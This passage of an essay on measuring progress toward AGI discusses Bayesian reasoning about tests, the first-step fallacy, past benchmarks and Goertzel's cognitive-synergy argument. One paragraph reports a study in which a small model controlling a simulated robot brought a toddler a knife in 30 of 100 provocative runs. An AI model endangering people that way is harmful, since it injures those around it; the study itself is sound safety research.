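The disagreement Goertzel and Wigmore described, over whether a test has a shortcut, is largely about the values in the first column. The 90% figure matters much less. Lowering it to 60% in the 5% row reduces belief after a pass from 67% to 57%.

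But the 90% matters a great deal after a failure. Suppose only 10% of far-along systems could pass the coffee test, because most of them have no body, and 5% of other systems could. A failure would then lower the belief that a system is far along only from 10% to 9.5%.

The share of other systems that pass can also rise over time. Few people build systems specifically for a new test, but many do once it is famous or carries a prize. A pass then deserves less weight than it would have in the test's first year.

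Russell Wallace argued in the 2011 discussion that no single test is of much use, because a system may ace it and be unable to do anything else. He recommended a compound test of many tasks. Bayes' rule supports him if the results are independent among far-along systems and also among the others. With ten such tests, each so weak that half of the other systems pass, passing all ten raises the probability that a system is far along from 10% to about 97%. But if a single trick, such as having seen the answers, is enough to pass all ten, then ten passes are worth no more than one, and the probability rises only to 17%.

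### The first-step fallacy

Anyone who calls a system "far along" assumes that its successes lie on a path to AGI. The first-step fallacy is to assume that an early success must lie on such a path. This criticism goes back to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Its backers expected to solve machine translation within about five years.

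Bar-Hillel came to believe the step from no translation to poor translation was much smaller than the step from poor to good. In 1960 he gave the example of the sentence "The box was in the pen," written about a toy box that a child had lost and then found. Readers know the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel could not see how a program would ever identify the right meaning. Six years later, a committee advising the US government found the results of machine translation disappointing, and most of the funding disappeared.

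The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended the charge to AI as a whole. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared AI researchers to someone claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, put this error first among the four she discussed in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The monkey's height can't show what fraction of the way to the moon it has come, because no amount of climbing will get it there. This is true even though height has equal units and a true zero, and rises with every branch.

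The usual reply is that general methods have kept improving for decades. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the task. Later language models fit this well. The same basic method, predicting the next piece of text, led with more data and computation from GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs in 2019, to GPT-4, which passed professional exams in 2023. Language models also easily handle Bar-Hillel's example of the word "pen". He was right that the dictionaries and rules of 1954 would not produce good translation, but he was too pessimistic about what another method could do.

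Goertzel made a similar misjudgement in 2011, when a reader proposed the Hutter Prize as a measure that nobody could game. The prize rewards programs that compress a large sample of Wikipedia. Goertzel answered that small advances would come from tinkering, dramatic ones would take something like a human mind, and intermediate progress "may not be feasible". But predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically the same task, and successive language models have filled much of that middle ground. (They can't compete for the prize itself, which counts the size of the program.)

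None of this proves that language models will lead to AGI. Sutton called them a dead end in 2025 because they learn from human text instead of their own experience. In 2024, François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He argued that the success of language models had drawn attention away from other ideas and ended the open publication of leading research. If he was right, a company could raise its test scores every year and still delay AGI.

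Language models have made progress on generalizing to novel situations, contrary to the most sweeping critics, who say they have made none on any of the problems that matter. DeepMind's MuZero mastered 57 Atari games but needed new training for a 58th. Astra works out games it has never seen without being told the rules, and AGI Society notes that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. The other problems these critics typically list are planning at several levels of detail, learning continually after training, learning from video, learning from few examples, and reliability.

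The critics have a better case on continual learning. Astra's training does not continue while it plays, so it can keep what it learns about a game only in its working context. It scored 99.9% when the harness preserved its reasoning between moves, but at best 62.7% when it had only the notes it chose to keep. This is progress on continual learning if notes count as a kind of memory, but a workaround if learning must change the model itself.

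A critic can also accept the progress but credit something other than language modelling for it. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Gary Marcus as finding Astra "pretty impressive". Marcus felt vindicated because Astra builds explicit symbolic models of the world in some of its best work, an approach he had recommended for years.

### How earlier tests turned out

**Chess.** In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second on special-purpose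 chips and scored them by rules its makers had tuned with grandmasters' help. It could not play draughts or discuss poetry. IBM retired it, and its design contributed little to later work on general AI.

**Go.** Attention then moved to Go, which has too many possible moves for that kind of search. In July 1997 the *New York Times* suggested that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming as good as the real thing, and quoted an astrophysicist who thought it might take a century. Nearly nineteen years later, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. AlphaGo had learned from human games and from playing against itself.

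Unlike Deep Blue, AlphaGo had successors that could do more. In 2017, AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without studying human games, and laboratories later used related trial-and-error methods to teach language models to reason. But none of these programs had general intelligence, and even superhuman Go programs were less reliable than they seemed. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program with a strategy that a good human player could easily counter.

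The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the **Winograd schema** test in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing Test. In one item, the system reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and must say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque believed a system that reliably answered such questions would very probably be doing what people call thinking. At a contest in 2016, the best entry scored 58%, not far above guessing. By 2019, a language model with extra training on similar questions had scored 90%.

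Systems did well on the test partly by using a shortcut. To decide what "they" refers to in "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a system can pick the animal that most often appears near the word "predators". When Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues removed many such items from a new set of 44,000, the best score fell to 79%, compared with 94% for people. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), two of Levesque's original collaborators and three other researchers accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that the machines had acquired common sense.

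**The Turing Test.** Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. In 2014, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 of 30 judges, though its supposed age and poor English gave it an excuse for mistakes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a stricter version in 2025, in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time and had to decide which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

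GPT-4.5 achieved that result after the researchers instructed it to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without the role, judges chose it as the human only 36% of the time. The instructions did not make the model more intelligent, so the test partly measures acting. *Chapter 8 AGI-ism* (Duignan, 2026) quotes the claim in a *Nature* article that "the long-standing problem of creating AGI has been solved." The article relied partly on this result, but most researchers did not change their views much.

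In all four cases, supporters of the test underestimated how easily a system could pass without being an AGI. This is a reason to choose a lower row of the Bayes table for the next famous test. However, four well-known cases are a small and unrepresentative sample, and the systems that passed the later two tests were far more general than Deep Blue, although passing did not show that they had general intelligence. The programs that won at chess and Go were designed for those games, while the language models that passed the Winograd schemas and the Turing Test could also translate, summarise and write code.

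### Where the four tests of 2011 stand

The closest thing to an official scorecard is a table the AGI Society published in September 2026, which lists GPT-6 Astra's results against tests that researchers have proposed over the years. For the Turing Test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, the entry is "Prior GPT evidence", meaning that the table relies on results from earlier models rather than a trial of Astra. The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an unreleased model, while Astra formalized and checked the proof.

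No robot has publicly passed the full coffee test, but several have done parts of it. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a robotic arm with seven joints that takes a spoken request, finds a mug by working out how to open unfamiliar drawers, and mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle. It can adjust if somebody moves the mug. Because it is only an arm, it can't enter a house on its own, as the full test requires.

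Physical Intelligence's robot model π0.7 can operate an espresso machine without extra training on that task. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that a person can't simply tell it to make toast. It usually succeeds if someone gives it step-by-step instructions. In an early experiment with an air fryer, rewording the instructions for half an hour raised the success rate from 5% to 95%. When the model needs this kind of help, the person writing the instructions does much of the planning that the coffee test is meant to examine.

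The best evidence on unfamiliar homes comes from the robot maker Figure. Adcock (2026), its chief executive, announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its humanoids to work there "without any new training". The jobs were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"* gives the scoring rules. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, for example, with no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a human counted as a failure.

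The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure also tested a model with the same hardware and task training, but without the earlier training on a huge collection of recorded human behaviour, and it succeeded in 9% of attempts. None of the test jobs made up more than 1.9% of that collection, so the gain probably came from more than practice at those jobs. The homes and objects were new to the robots, but they had already practised these three jobs in other places.

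Other results suggest the same thing but don't prove it. Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports 91% success in real, unfamiliar interiors for an Apple system trained in 1,000 virtual homes, but that rate can't be compared with Figure's because the tasks were different. In a Shanghai convenience store, six humanoids completed 1,730 tasks during a 24-hour shift, including preparing food, but two of them failed their assessments after struggling with cleaning and stock (Tech Times UK, *Even Robots Can Get Fired as Two Humanoid Workers Fail*, 2026).

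General-purpose models are also moving into robotics. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Astra, has beaten the best specialised robot models at handling objects. The paper's own experiments show that a good score on a text test is poor evidence of how a model will behave when it controls a robot. Anthropic's Claude models nearly always behaved safely when they read about a household situation. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation, they often misunderstood what was around them, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so these are not everyday rates.

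A robot could plausibly pass the coffee test within a year or two. The main obstacle is reliability, because the robot has to succeed at every stage. If it gets each of six stages right 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it completes the whole test only 53% of the time.

**Story understanding.** Language models answer both plain and abstract questions about short written stories about as well as people do, and some also accept video. The 2011 description set no pass mark, so no one can say exactly when machines passed. Contamination is a particular worry because a model's training data may include the story and many essays about it. Marzena Karpinska and colleagues avoided this in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) by asking readers of recently published novels to write pairs of similar statements, one true and one false. The best model at the time judged both statements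 correctly in 56% of the pairs, while people did so in 97%. Models have improved greatly since, but the gap shows how much a familiar story can inflate a model's score.

Nobody seems to have tested a leading model on the whole elementary school reading curriculum, probably because models were soon doing well on exams for adults. In 2023, GPT-4 outscored about 93% of test-takers on the reading and writing part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Models may still struggle with picture books, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing in 2025 but only four out of ten for visual processing.

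**An arbitrary video game.** On a literal reading, DeepMind came close to passing this test in 2015, though most researchers would say this isn't what the test was meant to measure. Using only the screen image and the score, a single learning program reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 Atari games. It had to learn each game from scratch, which took about 38 days of play.

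Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are much closer to the test's purpose. Astra also needed few moves, though ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the near-perfect run cost about $19,000. However, the games are simple grids that lack the sound, speed and 3D worlds of the commercial games Adams and colleagues had in mind. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 could already follow instructions in some unfamiliar 3D games, using only the picture and a virtual keyboard and mouse. No published trial appears to cover games of every kind.

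The order in which machines mastered these tasks would have surprised many people in 2011. A ten-year-old can make coffee long before they can discuss the themes of a novel, but machines could discuss the novel first. Someone who had treated the four tests as evenly spaced milestones would have underestimated how quickly machines would learn to read and how long they would take to learn to work in a kitchen.

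### Averaging over theories

An observer may not know which theory of intelligence to apply to these results, and may want a single percentage anyway. One option is to weight each theory by its probability and take the average. Suppose that a system has covered 80% of the distance according to a theory that counts separate abilities, 25% according to one that counts jobs, and 5% according to one that requires nearly all the interacting components to be in place. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is

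0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.3 × 5 = 32 + 7.5 + 1.5 = 41 percent.

A test result can change the theories' weights as well as their fractions. Suppose the system passes a new test, and the theories implied a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that it would. Bayes' rule changes the weights to about 0.67, 0.28 and 0.06. Even if each theory's fraction stays the same, the weighted average rises from 41 to 61 percent.

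The first percentage is a share of abilities, the second a share of jobs and the third a share of a design, so their average doesn't measure any one thing. Weighting each percentage by the probability that its theory is true doesn't make the units match. Moral philosophers face the same difficulty when they are unsure which ethical theory is right, because a unit of value in one theory has no obvious equivalent in another.

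The average makes more sense if every theory first gives an estimate of the same quantity, such as the years of work remaining. The ability theory might give five years, because the last abilities are the hardest, and the job theory ten. The component theory might give only two, despite its 5 percent, if the missing components are nearly finished and the system will start working once they are connected. The weighted average is then 5.6 years, and the theory with the lowest percentage gives the shortest estimate.

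## The argument from cognitive synergy

The component theory in that example combined a low percentage with a short wait because, on that theory, a system achieves little until nearly all its parts work together. Goertzel and Wigmore used the same idea to argue that partial progress toward AGI may be in principle impossible to measure.

They began with the observation that in many complex systems a seemingly small change of structure can transform the behaviour of the whole. They called a high-level property *tricky* if its existence depends sensitively on the particulars of the system underneath. The beam of a laser is a simple example, because a slight misalignment of the mirrors can extinguish it. They proposed that general intelligence is tricky when computing resources are limited. (With unlimited resources, a simple program could in principle try every possible strategy and would not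 need a delicate design.)

General intelligence might be tricky for many reasons. One possible reason is cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components helping one another. In the OpenCog design, these components were several memory systems, each with its own way of learning.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. With limited resources, human-level intelligence needs several interacting components.
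2. Performance falls steeply when some of them are missing. If there are ten, a system with all ten reaches human level, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six can hardly do anything.
3. On any given task, some special-purpose system is much simpler than the six-component system and does much better.

Cognitive synergy is the idea that general intelligence needs several components working together, and that capability falls steeply when one is missing. Goertzel and Wigmore's *tricky cognitive synergy* adds that special-purpose systems can pass intermediate tests more easily than partly built general ones. If this holds, anyone who wants to pass such a test will do better to build a special-purpose system, so the best results will come from systems that are not on the way to AGI.

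They didn't believe in a literal list of ten components. Another design might need seven and work very badly with only five of them. The same pattern could appear in a system without separate parts, as its underlying quantities vary.

Goertzel and Wigmore gave two possible reasons why special-purpose systems would have the advantage. Components for a synergetic AGI may be harder to create, and they may have to be more complicated. A vision program for a coffee robot only has to locate the mug. In a general system, the vision component might also have to use input from the language component, respond to queries from memory and alert the planner when its results are uncertain. They said this matched their experience with OpenCog, where preparing a process for tight integration with the others usually took more work than preparing a similar one to run alone.

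Both reasons explain why a special-purpose system would be simpler and cheaper, but not why it would do the job better, since a complicated component can also be excellent. The claim that it would do better depends on the steep fall, because almost any working program will beat a system that can hardly do anything. Anyone who rejects the steep fall therefore has little reason to expect special-purpose systems to always do better.

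### A toy model with ten components

Goertzel and Wigmore kept their argument qualitative. An invented model, which is not theirs and doesn't describe any real system, makes it easier to see how much the argument implies. Give each of ten components a quality between 0 and 1, and let the system's score on a task be the product:

*P* = *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × … × *q*<sub>10</sub>

Suppose a special-purpose system scores 60% on the same task. The table assumes that the general system's ten components are equally good.

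| Quality of each component | General system's score | Special-purpose system's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 60 points |
| 0.8 | 11% | 49 points |
| 0.9 | 35% | 25 points |
| 0.95 | 60% | none |
| 1.0 | 100% | 40 points behind |

The general system scores lower than the other until its components reach about 95% of their full quality. A funder who compared the two systems at 90% would probably fund the wrong one. If the score were the average of the ten qualities instead of their product, the general system would overtake the other at 60%.

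The model penalizes missing components more than the 2011 example does, because a component with a quality of zero reduces the whole score to zero. If a missing component counts as 0.5 instead and the others are perfect, a system with eight of the ten components scores 25% and one with six scores 6%, which is close to what Goertzel and Wigmore described.

The steep fall by itself only makes progress hard to see. Every improvement to a component still raises the score, and someone who knew that the model was right could recover the average quality by taking the tenth root, so a score of 11% would imply an average quality of about 0.8. Low scores are a practical problem, though. On a test of 100 questions, a system with component qualities of 0.5 would average 0.1 correct answers and one with qualities of 0.6 would average 0.6, so both would usually score zero.

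The special-purpose system causes a worse problem, because the tenth root of its 60% is 0.95, which would make it look like a nearly finished AGI. To avoid that mistake, the examiner has to look inside the system and accept a theory about what its parts are for, but Goertzel and Wigmore had been looking for a measure that required neither.

### The replies of 2011

In the discussion of the post, Russell Wallace proposed using many tests instead of one, and Tim Tyler suggested having a machine generate them, as Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had reported doing. Goertzel answered that someone would still have to weight the tests, and that different weights would favor different systems. Suppose one system scores 80 on verbal tasks and 20 on physical ones, while another scores 40 and 70. The first wins 62 to 49 if verbal tasks get 70% of the weight, but loses 38 to 61 if they get 30%.

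He also pointed out that a bundle of specialised programs would beat an AGI on the average of many narrow tasks until the AGI was rather advanced. Another reader observed that such a bundle would be very useful if one more program chose which specialist should handle each problem. But even if specialised programs were better at every task, they might be an impractical way to cover all of them, because a thousand tasks would require a thousand programs, whereas a general system could learn many of the tasks without new engineering.

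Goertzel had the same doubts about the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, as about the text compression prize. He expected tricks to bring modest gains in both without much progress toward AGI.

Loosemore wanted to see a history of learning, and Goertzel joked that developers who staged one could even present it as a model of how the brain develops.

In the discussion below Goertzel and Wigmore's post, Goertzel considered a test in which an examiner gives systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watches how they learn to do them. He thought special-purpose programs, and bundles of them, might fail this test, though it would be complicated to run. This is a large concession, because the post had concluded that a narrow system would have the advantage on any test.

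He still expected the steep fall to show. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on unfamiliar tasks until they reached a critical level of completeness, when their abilities would jump and then improve steadily. He called this the "AGI Sputnik Moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled the world in 1957.

Unlike the general argument, this prediction can be shown to be false. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are a reasonable test of it. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% on them in August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September with the standard harness. These intermediate scores are evidence against a jump from almost nothing, but they aren't decisive. Scores that rise this quickly may be part of the jump, and the games test only some of what an AGI would have to learn.

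An anonymous reader made the simpler objection that it doesn't matter if a narrow program does better, as long as the general system keeps solving more tasks. A car crosses a car park faster than any toddler, but the distance a toddler can walk is still a good measure of the toddler's development. It is a good measure because toddlers are known to grow up, whereas researchers disagree about whether an unfinished AI system will develop into a human-level one.

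### Smoothness, evolution and injured brains

Loosemore largely agreed with Goertzel and Wigmore and restated the problem in terms of two spaces. A point *x* in mechanism space is a complete choice of how a system works, and a function *B* maps *x* to a point *B*(*x*) in behaviour space. Developers want *B* to be smooth, so that they can improve a system slightly by making a small change to it.

Loosemore believed that smoothness often fails. There may be a design *y* that behaves only a little better than *x* but works so differently that no series of small adjustments leads to it. The team keeps tuning *x* without success and doesn't know why. He called this a "You Can't Get There From Here" trap.

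Loosemore's trap is almost the reverse of trickiness. In a tricky system, a small change of mechanism makes a large difference to behaviour, so a system that performs poorly may be nearly finished. A system in Loosemore's trap may perform well with most of the work still to do, because a small improvement in behaviour requires a large change of mechanism. If both occur, a system's score could understate or overstate its progress.

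Loosemore expected trouble inside each component as well as between them. Goertzel agreed that most of OpenCog's modules were tricky internally, but thought that careful analysis could produce designs that would work after some tuning. Loosemore proposed staying as close as possible to the design of the human mind, because he thought evolution had found an unusually smooth region by trial and error.

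That remedy makes the steep fall harder to defend. Each of our ancestors had to survive with the brain it had, so the earlier stages must have been useful. Defenders can reply that these stages were useful for finding food, not for the tasks that define human-level intelligence. One reader of the post saw a large gap between humans and other primates, which would fit a late jump, but the gap looks larger than it was because the intermediate human species died out.

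Goertzel and Wigmore suggested that two-thirds of an AGI may not be much use, just as two-thirds of a human brain may not be. Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, found the idea of synergy familiar. Damage to any of several brain areas can impair working memory, because it depends on all of them working together. Psychologists can reliably measure that a patient has trouble planning, but find it hard to tell which underlying process has failed. They would like simpler tasks that isolate each process, but Michael noted that in AI, simple tasks are the easiest for special-purpose programs to do.

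Medical cases only partly support the steep fall. In 1953, surgeons treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain, and he could no longer form lasting memories of events. He still improved at tracing a star in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised, which suggests that the brain has separate memory systems. Two years after the surgery he scored 112 on an IQ test, somewhat above average, but he needed care for the rest of his life, so the loss was severe in ways the test didn't measure. Many children who lose half the brain to surgery learn to talk and go to school, though young brains can reorganise, and the remaining half may take over the missing half's functions.

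Goertzel saw one advantage for AI researchers in Michael's comparison. They can look inside a system, make a small adjustment and watch the effect.

### The formal model of 2017

The 2011 post ended with the hope that a future science of AGI would contain theorems confirming its conjectures. Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, took a step toward them by defining what it means for a component to be stuck. A component, which he calls a cognitive process, is stuck if it sees no likely move, held with confidence, that would leave the system much closer to its goals. In simplified notation,

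stuck = 1 − max<sub>*P*</sub> (*g* × *c* × *e* × *d*)

where *P* is a state of affairs the process might aim for, *g* is how far *P* would satisfy the goals, and *e* is the estimated chance that the process can bring *P* about. The system's confidence in those two estimates is *c* and *d*. If the best option has the values 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 in the order of the formula, the product is 0.32 and the process is 0.68 stuck.

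On this definition, two processes have synergy if in many situations exactly one of them is stuck. The synergy index averages the probability of such situations over different degrees of being stuck. Suppose for simplicity that a process is either stuck or not, and that each process is stuck 30% of the time. The index is 0 if they always get stuck together, 0.42 if they get stuck independently, and 0.6 if they never get stuck at the same time.

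The index reaches its highest possible value, 1, when one process is always stuck and the other never is, even though the stuck process contributes nothing. The index measures only the opportunity for one process to help another, so showing that help takes place requires separate evidence.

Goertzel conjectured that two processes have productive synergy when they work differently but each can translate the other's intermediate results with little effort. Processes that work in nearly the same way will fail in the same situations, and processes that have nothing in common can't use each other's unfinished work. In his example, a system knows that Bob is nice and tries to infer that Bob is helpful. Logical inference might take, say, 100 units of effort to get there directly. If translating the problem for an evolutionary learning process takes 10 units, solving it there takes 30 and translating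 the answer back takes 10, the system needs only half the effort.

Goertzel offered three conjectures but no theorems. Four years later, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) repeated the definition of cognitive synergy and still presented its link to resource use as a proposal.

The formal model also does not prove the steep fall. Processes that get one another unstuck might make a system robust when some are missing. To illustrate when they would, the table gives a hypothetical system's chance of finishing tasks of different lengths. The system has ten processes, each independently stuck half the time, and fails only if all ten are stuck at once.

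| Processes present | 1 step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 99.9% | 91% | 38% |
| Eight | 99.6% | 68% | 2% |
| Six | 98.4% | 21% | almost 0% |

With these invented numbers, losing four of ten processes barely affects a single step but ruins a long task. The steep fall would then occur on long tasks, while short tests could show steady progress. Real AI models also do short tasks more reliably than long ones, but this is weak evidence for synergy because errors accumulate over a long task in any system.

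### The challenge from language models

The argument rests on a wider belief that creating broad, strongly generalizing intelligence is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating narrower systems. Goertzel named this belief the core AGI hypothesis in 2014. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023), most researchers in the AGI conference community had worked from some version of it since 2006, while people who came to AGI through the success of deep learning tended to think that existing systems would reach AGI by gradual improvement.

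Language models are the newcomers' best evidence. Willison (2026) quotes the novelist Robin Sloan, who listed landmark systems from the Perceptron of the 1950s to the protein-folding program AlphaFold, each built for its own purpose. Sloan wrote that training a language model also had a purpose, but that it unexpectedly "opened a wormhole" to a vast range of actions.

The AGI Society's figures for GPT-6 Astra show how broad that range has become. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. With tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. If Astra is an incomplete AGI, the steep fall should have prevented middling scores on so many different tasks.

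Goertzel replied in 2023 that language models are not incomplete AGIs but "closed-scope" AI, meaning that they handle a fixed range of tasks, which looks unlimited only because the internet contains examples of so many. On this view, a language model is an enormous special-purpose system, and the 2011 argument predicted its success.

The reply keeps the conclusion but drops part of the argument for it. Goertzel and Wigmore had said that the special-purpose system would be much simpler than the incomplete general one, but a model trained on much of the internet is hardly simple. Astra's results on games it had never seen are also hard to reconcile with a fixed range of tasks.

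Special-purpose systems keep an advantage on some tasks. Chess programs, for example, still beat language models at chess. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a small program without neural networks that solves visual puzzles by searching for the shortest program that explains the examples. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, about the same as leading entries in the 2025 contest scored on the private puzzles. It cost $0.000035 per puzzle, less than a five-thousandth of what those entries cost.

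But the argument requires that every task have a simpler, specialised system that does it better, and language models have made this implausible. In 2023 Goertzel noted that specially tuned systems still held many of the best results on standard language tests, though he called the breadth of a single model unprecedented. By 2026, Astra had beaten the best specialised robot models at handling objects. Nobody has built a simpler program that does better than language models at a task as open as discussing any subject a stranger brings up.

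The gaps in language models offer a stronger defence of cognitive synergy. Goertzel compared the models of 2023 with the Standard Model of Mind, a summary by AGI and cognitive-science researchers of the parts a human-like mind needs. He credited the models with a sophisticated working memory for language, but they had no lasting memory of their own experiences. They could describe a procedure in words but lacked the kind of skill memory that people have. He predicted that crudely attaching a store of memories would not be enough, because the model would need to use them throughout its planning and reasoning.

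Companies have since attached many other components to their language models. In a 2026 debate that Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel noted that commercial systems combine a language model with outside memory and with programs that run its code or check its proofs. These programs supply the contact with reality that he thinks the model lacks. He cited the accidental release of about 600,000 lines of code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as a sign of how much hand-built software surrounds the model. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel similarly attributed memory across sessions to "hacking scaffolding", not to better models.

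All this supports the claim that capable systems need several interacting parts. In a small example from Case and Danger, combining AlexNot with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest produced a score of 31.53%, better than either achieved alone. A single network may also have cooperating parts. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026) argues that advanced models reason more accurately because they simulate several interacting agents internally. If so, training may improve many components together, and developers need not build them one by one.

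There is much less evidence for a steep fall. Astra lost a little over a third of its ARC-AGI-3 score when the harness did not preserve its reasoning between moves. That is a serious impairment, but it doesn't show what would happen if three more parts were missing. If each loss multiplied the score by the same factor, four losses would leave about 16% of the original score, but if each subtracted the same number of points, nothing would remain after three.

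Language models also bear on Loosemore's traps. Training changes billions of a model's internal numbers in small steps, each chosen because it should slightly improve the model's predictions. This would not work so well if small changes rarely improved behaviour, but the steps all stay within one architecture. Goertzel told Shapira that models still suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material destroys old knowledge. He doubts that more computing power will fix this without better learning algorithms. If he is right, continual learning will require at least one large change of mechanism.

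### When weak results count against a project

Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results, because a lack of them need not mean that a project is on the wrong path. This follows if their premises are true, but weak results are no reason to believe that a project is on the right path, since projects with bad designs produce them too. If 5 of 100 AGI projects have a sound design and all 100 do poorly for ten years, an outsider who picks one at random still has a 5% chance of picking a sound one.

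A project could use this argument to explain away any disappointing result. Around 2007, Goertzel gave several talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". He later told Shapira that the world hadn't really tried, because the people who controlled the money held back until ChatGPT appeared. He may be right, but if a project can blame weak results on missing components, and missing components on a lack of money, it is hard to say what would count as failure.

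Goertzel and Wigmore anticipated the suspicion that they were trying to avoid having their work measured, and denied it. They wrote that they would love to have a rigorous test to show sceptics and funders, and that they would celebrate if somebody found one.

Goertzel's most recent proposal, *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (the initials stand for recursive self-improvement and artificial superintelligence), goes further toward meeting the worry. It describes a 2026 project in which AI agents help build a more general system. They add one mechanism, compare the new version with the old one under the same conditions, and keep the mechanism, set it aside or reject it. Goertzel himself raises the objection from synergy that performance might jump with all twenty key mechanisms in place but not with any nineteen. He replies that a good component should still improve many measurements as soon as it is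 added, even if it worsens a few. Deliberate reasoning, for example, should help with hard problems and may slow down work on easy ones.

This is a considerable change of emphasis from 2011. It fits the toy model, in which raising one component from 0.5 to 1 always doubles the score, whatever the other nine are at. If the others are at 0.5, the score rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. That gain is tiny next to a special-purpose system's 60%, but a sensitive enough comparison with the earlier version would show it. A project can therefore cite synergy to explain why it loses to specialized systems, but it can't easily do so to explain why it has added several supposedly good components and never improved on its own earlier results.

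The two views are still in slight tension. In another 2026 appeal, this one to investors and partners, Goertzel wrote that the big gain in intelligence comes "only when all the parts are effectively working together", and that this makes the approach hard to pursue for anyone seeking short-term rewards. Investors who accept this can still reasonably ask for the smaller gains that he says each part should bring.

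The new proposal also turns parts of the old argument into things to measure. For each test, Goertzel wants developers to train special-purpose systems to do as well as they can, which shows how large the specialists' advantage is and whether the test has a shortcut. To look for synergy, he would compare versions with every combination of the mechanisms under study. With two mechanisms, *X* and *Y*, the extra benefit of having both is

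*S*(*XY*) − *S*(*X*) − *S*(*Y*) + *S*(0)

where *S*(0) is the score with neither. If the system scores 40 with neither, 45 with *X*, 43 with *Y* and 60 with both, synergy accounts for 12 of the 20 points gained.

The measured synergy depends on the unit, as a progress fraction does. Suppose a system scores 10 with neither mechanism, 20 with either one and 40 with both. Each mechanism alone adds 10 points and the two together add 30, so synergy accounts for 10. Measured in doublings, each mechanism adds one whether or not the other is present, so there is no synergy.

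Goertzel lists ways the project could fail. For example, the mechanisms might not help one another, or human helpers might have to keep rescuing the system. He says the method would at least make such failures measurable. Testing every combination of mechanisms quickly becomes impractical, because three mechanisms require 8 versions of the system and twenty require more than a million. Testing his claim about twenty mechanisms versus nineteen would require only 21 versions, the complete system and one version without each mechanism, but all twenty mechanisms would have to be built first.

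## Intelligence as a list of abilities

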